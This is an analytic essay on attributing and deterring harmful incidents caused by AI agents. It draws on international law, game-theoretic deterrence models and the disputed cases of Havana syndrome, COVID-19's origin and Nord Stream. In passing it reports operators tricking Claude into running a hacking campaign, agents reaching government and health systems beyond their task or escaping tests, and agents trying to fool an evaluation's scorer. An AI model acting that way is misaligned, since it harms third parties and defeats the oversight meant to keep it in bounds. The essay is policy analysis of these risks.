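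The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this didn't make it responsible for their abuses. The United States would have been responsible only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice declined in 2007 to use that test for state responsibility. A government that gives hackers money and software may therefore escape responsibility for a particular attack under Article 8.

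A government that merely knows about an operation is further still from the test. In September 2026 American security agencies accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of copying the abilities of American models by training on their outputs. According to La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026), the agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The phrase is careful. It claims neither that Beijing ordered the copying nor that it controlled the companies, and each of those claims would need its own evidence. (A state may have a separate duty not to let others use its territory to harm foreign states, but governments disagree about what that duty requires online.)

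If Chinese officers ran GTG-1002, what they did with Claude was China's act under Article 4. If contractors ran it, the approvals Anthropic recorded would show that the contractors controlled Claude, but investigators would still have to show that the state instructed or controlled the contractors. An AI company's logs are unlikely to settle that unless someone included the government's instructions in a prompt.

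The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its orders, although there is a firm rule for human officials. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they were acting in their official capacity. For private groups, the Commission's commentary on Article 8 suggests asking whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A state that had effective control of the group remains responsible even if the group ignored a particular instruction.

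The articles deal with the conduct of people and organisations, so an AI agent counts as neither an official nor a private group. The most natural approach is to treat it as equipment and look at the people who launched it. Suppose intelligence officers tell an agent to copy a foreign ministry's files, and the agent wipes a hospital's server to hide its route. Launching the agent was an official act, so the state couldn't attribute it to someone else. The state could still argue that nobody intended to harm the hospital, but that would help it only under rules that require intent.

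If a contractor launched the agent on the state's instructions, the legal outcome is harder to predict. Wiping the server helped the mission by hiding the theft, so it may count as incidental to it. But the state could reply that it ordered the contractor only to spy. No international court has decided such a case.

A strict reading would also give governments a reason to supervise their agents less. Every human approval is evidence that a person wanted the next step, so a government that wants to deny responsibility might set a vague goal and approve none of the steps. It would be perverse to reward this, so a court could instead ask whether the state should have foreseen what its agent would do, but the best evidence would be the state's own tests of the agent.

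### Where the comparison with cyberattacks fails

In each of the four older cases, a person had decided to attack, and the difficulty was finding out who. When an AI agent carries out an attack, it may be that nobody decided to attack, which undermines several of the clues that investigators of human hackers depend on.

| Clue | What it may show about human hackers | Problem when an AI agent did the work |
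|---|---|---|
| Working hours | The country they work in | The agent can work all night, so only the times of human approvals are informative |
| Language mistakes | Their native language | A model writes fluently in most major languages |
| Familiar methods | Which group they belong to | Many unrelated customers use the same model |
| Sophistication | Whether they are amateurs | An amateur can rent it |
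| Choice of target | Who benefits | The target may have been useful only for the agent's task |

The last problem is the most serious, because the strategic level depends on motive, and asking who benefits only helps if somebody meant to benefit. In two incidents within about five weeks of each other, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems packages to contact British government websites and got into an Australian health portal. The agents were looking up public information, and as far as anyone knows, no government gained anything. An analyst who assumed that a state was responsible could still easily have found one that spies on both countries.

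Shared tools made attacks hard to attribute even before AI. NotPetya spread partly through a hacking tool stolen from the National Security Agency, though the United States was not behind the attack. But investigators also learn to recognise groups of human hackers by their habits. When Claude chooses the commands, many of the patterns come from Claude instead of the group. Two rival intelligence services that use the same model may therefore leave more similar traces than they did when their own staff chose the commands. Investigators would do better to study what people still contribute, such as the servers they rent, the targets they pick and the custom software they build around the model.

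Stolen keys made Microsoft's customers look like culprits, and they could make a government look like one too. Anthropic reports that a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys to AI accounts. If one of those keys had belonged to a government contractor, the developer's logs would have looked like evidence of a state operation.

In other respects an AI agent is easier to investigate than a person. Rid and Buchanan argued that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. When attackers use a hosted model, its developer may see more than any of the victims' governments. Anthropic says it mapped the full extent of GTG-1002's activity in about ten days. It could see the false story that the operators told Claude and when they stepped in, whereas a human hacker's conversation with his supervisor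 may leave no record. Investigators lose this advantage if a state runs an open-weight model on its own computers, and it's of little use if the developer answers to the suspected government.

An AI agent used in an attack may leave notes. Claude kept files for GTG-1002 on the services it had found, the passwords it had stolen and the progress of each attack, so that another operator could take over. Rid and Buchanan observe that human attackers reliably make mistakes, and a future attacker may mistakenly leave an agent's notes on a hacked server.

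## How does doubt about the culprit affect deterrence?

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to punish the attacker. The threat works only if potential attackers expect the victim to carry it out, and a victim that isn't sure who attacked may hold back. In the border-dispute example, investigators were about 61% sure that the neighbour's army had ordered the attack on the hospital. Whether that is sure enough for the government to punish the neighbour depends on what it gains by punishing the right party and loses by punishing the wrong one.

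### How sure does a government have to be?

Suppose that punishing the guilty party is worth B and punishing an innocent one costs C. If the probability of guilt is p, retaliation is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive only if

p > C ÷ (B + C)

With B = 1 and C = 3, the government should retaliate only if it is more than 75% sure, so 61% isn't enough. The threshold depends on the punishment. Expelling a few diplomats by mistake might cost about as much as expelling the right ones gains, which gives a threshold of 50%. If bombing the wrong country is 19 times as bad as bombing the right one is good, the threshold is 95%. (These values are invented.)

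A government can know a lot about an AI incident and still not reach the threshold. Suppose the hospital finds traces of an agent run by a developer in the neighbouring country. Investigators think there is a 45% chance that the neighbour's government ordered the attack, a 35% chance that the agent escaped from a test, a 10% chance that criminals were misusing it, and a 10% chance that the agent did nothing and the hospital's own software failed. They are 90% sure that the agent deleted the records, but no suspect is close to the 75% threshold.

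Ordinary cyberattacks can also have several suspects. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American systems. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but rogue Chinese civilians or another country might have been responsible. In each case someone would have chosen to attack, whereas with an AI agent there may be a large chance that nobody intended the incident.

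### A model with several suspects

The threshold describes a single decision after an attack, but potential attackers can anticipate that decision. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal representing all its evidence, such as the servers involved and the style of the code. It combines the signal with how often it expects each suspect to attack, and retaliates against any suspect whose probability of guilt is above the threshold.

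The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. The defender may miss an attack, as Iran did for a long time with Stuxnet. It may blame the wrong attacker, as in Solar Sunrise. Or it may see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the intruders were testers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to imitate Russians.

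An attacker in the model weighs its gain from attacking against how much the attack would increase its risk of punishment, not against the total risk. The prospect of punishment after some piece of evidence doesn't deter a country at all if that evidence is just as likely to turn up when the country has done nothing.

The main result is that one suspect's aggression encourages the others. Suppose a certain kind of server appears in 80% of country X's attacks and 20% of country Y's. If both attack equally often, the defender is 80% sure of X when it finds such a server, and retaliates. If Y then doubles its attacks, the same server points to X with a probability of only 67% (0.8 ÷ 1.2). The defender holds back, and X can attack more freely although nothing about X or the evidence has changed. (These numbers are invented, but the effect is the model's own.)

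A defender therefore can't safely ignore its less aggressive adversaries. If it assumed that every attack came from the most aggressive one, all the others could attack without risk. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, applies this to American policy and argues that focusing only on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to attack. The model also predicts that attackers planning a false flag will prefer to imitate suspects that are already aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a defender readily believes evidence against such a suspect. Russian hackers' use of Iranian tools in the Middle East, which American officials reported in 2019, fits this prediction.

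### When better evidence weakens deterrence

More surprisingly, improving a defender's evidence can lead to more attacks. In a hypothetical example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israel's attacks, but signals that point to Saudi Arabia are always correct. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50%.

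Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but it gets signals that point to Saudi Arabia. Those signals are now right only 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating after them, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence after a signal that points to Israel falls from 76% to 62%, and it stops retaliating after those signals too. In the end Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can and Iran never responds, which leaves Iran worse off than if it had not detected the additional attacks.

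Looking for conclusive proof can also weaken deterrence. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When they don't find it, they are more likely to suspect a false alarm, so they retaliate less often after evidence that used to be enough. In this example, the probability that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third, even though the Americans have strictly more information.

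Other improvements always help in the model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks whose culprits the defender can identify correctly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open whether AI will help investigators. AI may make false flags easier and leave fewer human clues, but it may also help investigators combine many sources of information. If Baliga and colleagues are right, the answer depends on which errors AI reduces. A tool that finds ten times as many intrusions but often blames the wrong country could do more harm than good.

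A government can improve deterrence by committing in advance to retaliate, for instance through a published military doctrine. In the model, the best policy increases retaliation only after some kinds of evidence. In one example, commitment raises the probability of retaliation after strong evidence from 50% to 75% and lowers it after weak evidence from 50% to zero. The greater threat of retaliation after strong evidence prevents attacks, which makes weak evidence more likely to be a false alarm.

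In the model, mild punishments can also weaken deterrence. They require less certainty about the culprit, which makes them appealing to an unsure government. But a government that has a mild option may use it in cases where it would otherwise have used a harsh one, and attackers who expect this have less to fear.

### Why a victim may tolerate an attack it can trace

A victim may hold back for reasons other than uncertainty. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, study a "blame game" with one attacker and one victim. The attacker may be vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it. The victim may be knowledgeable, meaning that it can trace the attack convincingly and tell whether the attacker is vulnerable. After an attack, the victim chooses whether to blame the attacker. Doing so helps the victim if the attacker is vulnerable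 but otherwise hurts it, perhaps by showing that the victim can't do anything. Staying silent can also harm the victim, as when the public gets angry at a government that does nothing.

A victim who isn't knowledgeable has to rely on v, its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. If B is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C the cost of blaming an invulnerable one, and n the cost of silence, the victim should blame the attacker when

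v > (C − n) ÷ (B + C)

If a government loses nothing by staying silent, the right-hand side is the same as in the retaliation rule. With B = 1 and C = 3, raising n from 0 to 1 lowers it from 75% to 50%, so public pressure makes governments accuse on weaker grounds. A government can be certain who attacked and still have a low v because it doubts that an accusation would do any good, so v isn't the probability of guilt.

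A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker, but rationally tolerates an attack by an invulnerable one whenever an accusation would do the victim more harm than silence. For example, when Israel bombed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrians could presumably tell who had done it but didn't immediately blame Israel. Edwards and colleagues explain that accusing Israel and then doing nothing would have made Syria look weak. After the theft of the Democratic Party's emails in 2016, silence became more damaging as public anger grew. The United States eventually blamed Russia, although President Obama doubted that shaming it would work.

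Better attribution rarely helps the victim in this game, because an attacker invulnerable to blame will attack no matter how good the evidence is. To deter a vulnerable attacker, the victim has to make attacks less profitable or blame more damaging. Edwards and colleagues do see a benefit if both sides improve, because a country that can't tell whether blame would hurt its opponent may attack first.

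The game has only one possible attacker, so it is less informative than Baliga and colleagues' model about choosing between suspects. But it explains why governments sometimes say nothing about attacks they have already traced, which the other model does not. Both models require estimates of quantities that nobody can measure well, such as how much a state fears being blamed.

### "The model did it by itself"

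Neither model includes an AI agent that attacks without orders, so the conclusions below extend the models to that case and are less certain than the results above.

A state accused of a cyberattack has usually denied involvement, but it can now say that an AI agent escaped from a test. This excuse was hard to believe before 2026. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* observes that even casual followers of AI news heard that summer about agents hacking outsiders during evaluations. An accused state can cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents as precedents.

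The excuse that an attack was an accident becomes more useful as real accidents become more common, much as one attacker benefits from another's aggression. Suppose that attacks by a state's escaped agents leave the same traces as attacks the state ordered, and that the victim retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure the state ordered the attack. If escaped agents cause two attacks a year, the state can order six more without crossing the threshold, because six out of eight is exactly 75%. If they cause four, it can order twelve. The accidents protect the state even if it never lies about an attack.

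An escaped agent resembles a false alarm in Baliga and colleagues' model, because the victim sees an attack that nobody chose to make. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model, so keeping test agents contained would probably also help deter deliberate attacks. The comparison is imperfect because false alarms in the model do no damage and nobody can influence how often they happen. A state can influence how often its agents escape, and if it values having escapes as an excuse, it has less reason to prevent them.

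The excuse can work even against a victim that knows it is false. Suppose the hospital's government has intercepted the order to attack but can't publish it without losing its source. The attacking state releases transcripts that appear to show the AI escaping, and the victim's allies find them plausible enough to refuse sanctions. In the blame game, the attacker is now less vulnerable to blame even though the victim is knowledgeable, so the victim may tolerate the attack.

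However, a state that blames its own agent admits that the agent belonged to it, which it would not do in an ordinary denial. Investigators can then ask to see the full transcripts and run the model. A refusal is some evidence against the state's account, though a military would probably refuse even if the account were true.

The opposite error is to punish an accident as an attack. In the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, players did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, set about a week after the attack. A president who struck back at China during that week would have deliberately attacked a country that hadn't attacked first, and China would have had to decide whether to respond. Edwards and colleagues show that an accident can end peace between two countries in this way if each would blame the other when attacked. *Preserving security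 in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that activity below the level of open conflict could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps.

Retaliation also can't be expected to discourage the agent itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reacted to the threat of disqualification by trying to learn how to fool the test's scorer. To prevent accidents, punishment has to change the behavior of the people who build and run agents.

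### Holding developers and host states answerable

Doubt about intent would matter less under a rule that held developers, or the countries that host them, responsible for any damage their agents do. In the hospital example, the government is only 45% sure that the neighbour ordered the attack, but 80% sure that either the neighbour ordered it or the developer let its agent escape. If the neighbour were responsible in both cases, the government's confidence would pass the 75% threshold. Investigators would mainly have to establish whose agent it was, which is usually much easier than establishing why it acted.

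The rule would also fill a gap. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* points out that in an operation like GTG-1002, responsibility is split between the state that directed it, the operators who tricked the model, and the company that ran it. Institutions such as NATO have no doctrine for that split. (The legal test for attributing conduct to a state is a separate matter, and the rule proposed here would go beyond it.)

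Israel tried something similar in 2008, when it announced after Islamic Jihad rocket fire from Gaza that it would hold Hamas accountable for every attack from the territory. In Edwards and colleagues' model, Hamas restrains Islamic Jihad if Hamas has more to lose from Israel's response than it gains from the rockets, and they wrote in 2017 that Hamas had usually done so. To the extent that the policy worked, it did so because Hamas could control what happened in Gaza. A government may be able to supervise a few large developers in the same way, but it can hardly supervise everyone who runs an open-weight model on a rented server.

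Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, two American writers on security, proposed in 2010 to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. Baliga and colleagues object that a server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, so the policy would often punish innocent countries. As the policy deterred more real attacks, a larger share of the remaining alarms would be false. This objection applies less to a rule about a developer's own agents, but a forged server name could still get the wrong country punished.

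Choosing the right penalty would also be hard. A state that has to pay only for the damage may decide that an attack is worth the price. But if the penalty is high enough to deter a deliberate attack, applying it to an honest mistake could cause a crisis. Countries with many leading developers would carry most of the risk, and the United States might have had to answer to Australia for the Medicare intrusion. These countries are therefore unlikely to accept harsh penalties. It seems more workable to make the developer always pay for the damage and to punish the state further only when there is strong evidence that it ordered the attack. This would make developers more careful without treating accidents as acts of war, but it would leave the state's excuse mostly intact.

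The most serious objection to making developers pay is that it would discourage them from disclosing incidents. Suppose an agent has done $10 million of damage, and its developer thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will trace it. Reporting the incident costs $10 million, while silence costs $2 million on average. The law would have to add a penalty of more than $40 million for concealment before reporting became cheaper, since 20% of $50 million is $10 million. (This ignores the developer's conscience and its reputation, which may matter a good deal.)

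The alternative, in which developers pay only if they were careless, also encourages secrecy, because their logs may show that they ignored warnings. If they must pay regardless of fault, they have less to lose by sharing the logs, but only after someone has identified the agent as theirs. Liability regardless of fault would therefore probably have helped with the RubyGems packages, which outsiders traced without OpenAI's help. In the Medicare case, where the victim hadn't noticed anything, it would have given OpenAI a reason not to send the email.

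## What have governments done when the cause stayed in dispute?

After an incident it can't explain, a government has to decide whether to retaliate, but it may also have to move people out of danger, pay the injured, change safety rules and decide how long to keep investigating. It can do most of this without naming a culprit. No major AI incident has stayed unexplained for years, so evidence of how governments behave in that position has to come from other fields. American officials still disagree about whether anyone attacked the diplomats who fell ill in Havana from 2016. American intelligence agencies disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory accident. The Nord Stream gas pipelines were clearly sabotaged in 2022, but the first suspect went on trial only in October 2026.

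### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats in Havana began reporting vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms like those of a head injury. Many said the symptoms had started with a sharp, localised sound. Canadian diplomats reported similar illnesses by early 2017, and American staff in other countries later did too. Reported cases have since passed 1,000, although officials say they have found other explanations for the vast majority.

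The American government acted within a year. In 2017 it suspended consular services in Havana and drastically reduced its staff there, according to *Revoked* (2026), an article on the Cuban news site 14ymedio. The government also expelled 15 Cuban diplomats. The State Department justified this by saying that Cuba had failed to protect the Americans. A host country must protect them whoever is threatening them, so the department didn't have to claim that Cuba had attacked anyone. President Trump went further and said he believed Cuba was responsible.

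14ymedio counts the illnesses among the reasons President Obama's rapprochement with Cuba ended. They probably made it easier to end, but Trump had already threatened to reverse it during his 2016 campaign. Canada had the same medical problem but much better relations with Cuba. It announced in January 2019 that it was removing up to half of its embassy staff, according to Global News' *‘Havana syndrome’ report doubting foreign role was flawed*, but it didn't retaliate against Cuba. The comparison suggests that the illnesses explain the evacuations, but that the expulsions had more to do with the existing relationship between Washington and Havana.

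Help for the patients took longer, but it also came without an established cause. In October 2021, the HAVANA Act allowed the CIA and the State Department to pay staff with brain injuries without proof that a foreign government had caused the injuries. Lillis (2026), in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*, reports that officials under President Biden stressed that the injuries were real and deserved compensation, even though they did not hold Russia responsible. Some of the medical evidence was of little use because doctors had tested some patients long after their symptoms began.

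Intelligence reviews of the anomalous health incidents reached different conclusions about their cause. In 2022 a panel said that pulsed electromagnetic energy from an outside source could plausibly have caused some of the episodes. In March 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, published its *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents*, in which most agencies considered it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. A second assessment in January 2025 agreed, though an official said that analysts couldn't rule out a foreign adversary's responsibility in a small number of cases. William Burns, the CIA's director under Biden, took office expecting to find that Russia had caused the illnesses, but gradually changed his mind when his investigation produced no conclusive evidence.

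In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the US government secretly paid more than $10 million for a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts. A government can consider an attack unlikely and still find the possibility worth $10 million to test. If the device can cause injuries like the patients', an attack becomes more plausible, but investigators would still need evidence that somebody had used one near them.

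In 2026 the official position changed without any published proof of an attack. In February the Pentagon moved its team on the illnesses into its research office and described them as "possibly sparked by adversarial technologies", according to *Pentagon vs. the Intelligence Community on Havana Syndrome*, a blog post by the patient advocate lenbermd. In March the heads of several agencies told Congress that the 2025 assessment should be dropped, while the CIA's director deferred to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. On 11 June her office withdrew both assessments, saying in a memo that analysts had left out intelligence that didn't fit, suppressed alternative views and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. The director of the National Institutes of Health, which ran the study, also said that the 2023 assessment had misrepresented it, according to New India Abroad.

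These criticisms may be justified, but withdrawing the finding that an attack was very unlikely doesn't establish that one happened. The withdrawal also affects Canada, whose government cited the 2023 assessment in a 2024 report that found no malicious foreign act. Canada had its own task force and outside experts, so its report doesn't depend entirely on the American assessment, but the two governments' agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would have been. A lawsuit that Canadian diplomats and their families filed in 2019 was still unresolved in 2026.

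The search continued after Gabbard left. In July, Biddle (2026) reported in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate* that a government task force had hired Anomaly 6, a company that tracks phones. In October, Blick's *Mysteriöses Havanna-Syndrom* relayed a journalist's report of at least six new suspected cases at a military hospital near Washington. The hospital had not commented. The United States has not formally accused any state of causing the illnesses or announced sanctions over them. It would probably have done both if it had proof of a Russian weapon. Proof of ordinary illness would have removed the reason for keeping the embassy short-staffed, though the patients would still have needed treatment.

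### The origin of COVID-19

The virus that causes COVID-19 may have passed to people from an infected animal or through a research accident, either in a laboratory or during sample collection. Such an accident wouldn't require anyone to have altered the virus. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* reports that nearly all the American agencies thought the virus was probably not genetically engineered, and that all of them rejected the idea that China had developed it as a weapon.

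Governments didn't need to know how the pandemic began to close schools or pay for vaccines. Measures to prevent another pandemic depend more on the answer, but governments adopted many of those without it too.

| Year | Evidence about the origin | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | American agencies say the virus was not man-made but leave open a laboratory accident | China bans eating wild land animals; the US ends a grant for bat virus research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology; Australia asks for an international inquiry |
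| 2021 | A joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China finds a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely"; American agencies disagree with one another | Biden orders a 90-day intelligence review; the WHO sets up a new expert group |
| 2023 | The Energy Department joins the FBI in favouring a laboratory accident | Congress orders the release of intelligence; the US bars the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years |
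| 2024 | No decisive new evidence | The US announces tighter oversight of risky research on pathogens |
| 2025 | The CIA also favours a research accident, with low confidence; the WHO's experts say China still hasn't supplied data they need | The White House tells the public that a laboratory leak caused the pandemic; the US stops funding dangerous research in China and pauses it elsewhere; WHO members adopt a pandemic agreement |
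| 2026 | Newly released memos confirm the agencies' split | ODNI publishes records under a headline that blames research at the Wuhan institute |

The American research rules mainly concern gain-of-function experiments, which can make a pathogen more infectious or more dangerous. The case for the rules depends much more on whether a laboratory could cause the next pandemic than on whether one caused the last, though supporters often cite Wuhan. There was good evidence of that risk before the Wuhan outbreak. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and infected several people, one of whom died. The United States had also paused funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017. Stricter rules would probably have come sooner if an accident in Wuhan had been proved. If the virus had been traced to a market animal instead, such rules would have had less political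 support, though they would have been nearly as sensible.

The American health department excluded the Wuhan institute from American funding, partly because the institute had failed to hand over laboratory records that the Americans had asked for. The department could impose this penalty without deciding whether the institute had caused the pandemic, and the penalty gave other institutes a reason to keep and share their records. However, it came more than three years after the outbreak and didn't lead the institute to hand over the missing notebooks.

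Asking for an inquiry could be expensive. Australia called for one into the origins of the pandemic, without accusing China of causing it. In the months that followed, China put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley and restricted other imports from the country. China gave commercial reasons, but few people in Australia believed them.

American agencies also put less effort into finding the origin of COVID than the public argument suggests. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a partisan newsletter article by Hart that favours the laboratory explanation, quotes an October 2023 memo about the main gaps in the evidence. The memo lists "No specific action planned" for the first two gaps. The Energy Department, which had just decided that a laboratory accident was more likely, replied that it had no authority to collect intelligence on the subject and depended on other agencies. In January 2025 the agencies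 still planned an outside panel to study the origin, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

The Trump administration seems to have chosen when to publish the CIA's new judgement, but not what it said. A memo dated 17 January, three days before Trump took office, already recorded the agency's change of position. The change followed a review that Biden's national security adviser had ordered in December, according to CBS News. John Ratcliffe, Trump's choice to lead the agency, released the judgement later that month, two days after he was sworn in, which made it look like a political decision. The statement kept the phrase "low confidence", and Fortune (2025) reported that officials thought the question might never be resolved without China's cooperation.

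The administration was less careful elsewhere. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (April 2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. On 18 June 2026 ODNI released nearly 400 pages under the headline claim that research funded by Anthony Fauci, the former head of the American infectious disease institute, had "sparked COVID". IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* comments that the documents are real but the science is far less settled than the headline suggests. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that one of the documents, a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that all the conditions for an accidental release were present at the Wuhan institute. This makes an accident plausible, but it is much weaker evidence that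 one happened, because the laboratory's safety would have been just as poor if the virus had come from a market.

The official claim is more confident than the agencies' last known assessments. In the January 2025 memo, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts within ODNI, still favoured contact with an animal. Readers can't judge the reasons on either side because the government withheld much of the text. A letter from ODNI (2026) lists seven other agencies and departments that removed information, most of them to protect classified material, and Hart says nine pages are completely blacked out.

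No American administration has publicly imposed sanctions on China for causing the pandemic. In March 2025 a federal judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion in a lawsuit against China, which hadn't defended the case. But the judgment was for hoarding protective equipment, and Missouri could win that claim without showing where the virus came from.

### The Nord Stream explosions

On 26 September 2022, explosions near the Danish island of Bornholm ruptured three of the four pipes built to carry Russian gas to Germany. Within three days the European Union and NATO had called the damage deliberate and promised a united response to attacks on their infrastructure, without naming a culprit. NATO said in October that it had doubled its naval presence in the Baltic and North Seas, a measure useful against any saboteur.

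After the Nord Stream pipelines were blown up, many in the West suspected Russia, but Western governments did not formally accuse it, according to DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*, which relays a BBC report. Russia had cut off the gas in Nord Stream 1 a few weeks earlier, and there were reports of suspicious Russian naval movements. President Putin blamed the United States and Britain. If German prosecutors are right, both sides wrongly suspected their main opponent.

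Germany, Denmark and Sweden investigated the Nord Stream pipeline explosions separately. Sweden declined to join a formal joint team because it considered its information too sensitive to share, even with these close partners. Russia asked the UN Security Council for an international inquiry in March 2023, but only China and Brazil voted with it, and the other twelve members abstained. Sweden and Denmark both closed their investigations in February 2024 without naming a culprit. Sweden said it lacked jurisdiction, and Denmark concluded that there had been sabotage but not enough grounds for a Danish criminal case.

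Germany continued its investigation, focusing on a group who had chartered a yacht, the Andromeda, in Rostock, and found traces of underwater explosives on board. Italian police arrested Serhii Kuznetsov, a former Ukrainian officer, in August 2025, and his trial in Hamburg opened on 14 October 2026. Prosecutors say that he led the team and that Ukrainian state bodies were behind the operation. He and the Ukrainian government deny it. Anews' *German court orders Nord Stream sabotage trial of former Ukrainian officer to* (2026) mentions press reports that the head of Ukraine's army oversaw the attack without President Zelensky's knowledge. If so, Zelensky could honestly deny knowing about the attack, but Ukraine would still be responsible for it, since states answer for officers who exceed their authority.

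The hearings have made the prosecution's account more credible but have not proved it. On 10 November a German military diver testified that skilled divers could have planted the charges from the yacht, according to Kommersant's *Немецкий суд погрузился на самое дно*. He thought a diver would need four to five minutes to reach 74 metres, would have about 15 minutes to work there, and might spend over two hours on the whole dive. This counters doubts that a small sailing boat was enough, but Russian or British divers could have done the same. On 1 December an elderly couple testified that they had seen six people who spoke a Slavic language aboard the Andromeda in a Swedish harbour, according to Ukraina.ru's *Как подорвали "Северные потоки"* (2026), an article in a Russian state outlet. Their description fits Ukrainians and Russians equally well. The evidence about Kuznetsov himself matters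 more, but his lawyers call it merely circumstantial.

The dispute now also covers whether the attack was justified. Outlook India's *Who Is Serhii Kuznetsov, The Ukrainian Ex-Officer On Trial Over Nord Stream?* reports that the defence considers the pipelines a legitimate target in Russia's war on Ukraine. A Polish court reasoned similarly in October 2025 when it refused to hand over a second suspect, Volodymyr Zhuravliov, saying that if Ukraine had organised the attack, the attack was justified and the responsibility was Ukraine's. Croatia detained Zhuravliov in August 2026, and he was awaiting extradition when the trial opened, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage*. On 27 October, the Hamburg court rejected a defence request to stop the case. It expected the trial to run until February.

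Germany has so far kept supporting Ukraine, though Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026) argues that the trial could strain that support. The same evidence might have had more effect in the autumn of 2022, when German leaders were still deciding what weapons to send and voters feared a winter without gas. If Russia had been proven responsible, NATO would have had to specify the response it had promised. The long uncertainty meant that governments didn't have to decide how to respond to either finding. This doesn't show that anyone prolonged the uncertainty on purpose, and the German investigators clearly didn't.

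### What difference did the doubt make?

In all three cases governments took some protective measures before they knew the cause, because a precaution can be worth taking even when the suspected cause is unlikely. If a precaution costs K and would prevent a loss of L if the suspected cause is real, it is worth taking when the probability of that cause is above K ÷ L. To use invented numbers, suppose isolating the hospital's AI agent costs $50,000 and would prevent another $1 million in losses if the agent deleted the bookings. Even a 6% chance that it did would justify isolating it. The retaliation example required a 75% probability because punishing the wrong country does serious harm. But precautions can also hurt innocent people. For several years after the American consulate cut its services, many Cubans had to travel to Guyana to apply for immigrant visas.

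Punishment was usually the step that was delayed. The United States has imposed no sanctions on a state over Havana syndrome or the origin of COVID-19, and the first Nord Stream trial began four years after the explosions. But doubt about the cause doesn't explain every delay. Much of the time in the Nord Stream case was spent finding and extraditing suspects, as happens in ordinary criminal cases. The American research rules of 2024 and 2025 came without decisive evidence about the origin of COVID-19, so it's hard to argue that officials had been waiting for such evidence.

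Governments have accused rivals readily, but have been slower to put those accusations into formal findings. Trump blamed Cuba for Havana syndrome, Western suspicion fell on Russia after the Nord Stream sabotage, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested in March 2020 that the American army might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. But CIA director William Burns gave up his suspicion that Russia was behind Havana syndrome, and Germany charged a former Ukrainian officer over Nord Stream while it was arming Ukraine. Being a rival doesn't make a suspect innocent, though. China would have been an obvious suspect in any investigation of an outbreak that began in Wuhan.

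All three disputes involved withheld evidence, but the motive is harder to establish. China had an interest in concealing a laboratory accident, but it would also have resented foreign inspectors if no accident had happened. American agencies have real sources to protect, as they did after the attack on Sony, but the same secrecy can hide weak reasoning. In May 2026 a CIA officer named Erdman told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that officials had spent years covering up the truth about COVID-19 and that findings on Havana syndrome were stuck between agencies. He gave one side of a bitter internal dispute. The administration's own conduct is better evidence that it used intelligence selectively, because it declassified documents that supported a laboratory leak and released them under a headline that its agencies' assessments didn't support. The Hamburg trial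 counts against a general rule that governments withhold unwelcome evidence, since prosecutors there are presenting evidence that their government had little reason to want.

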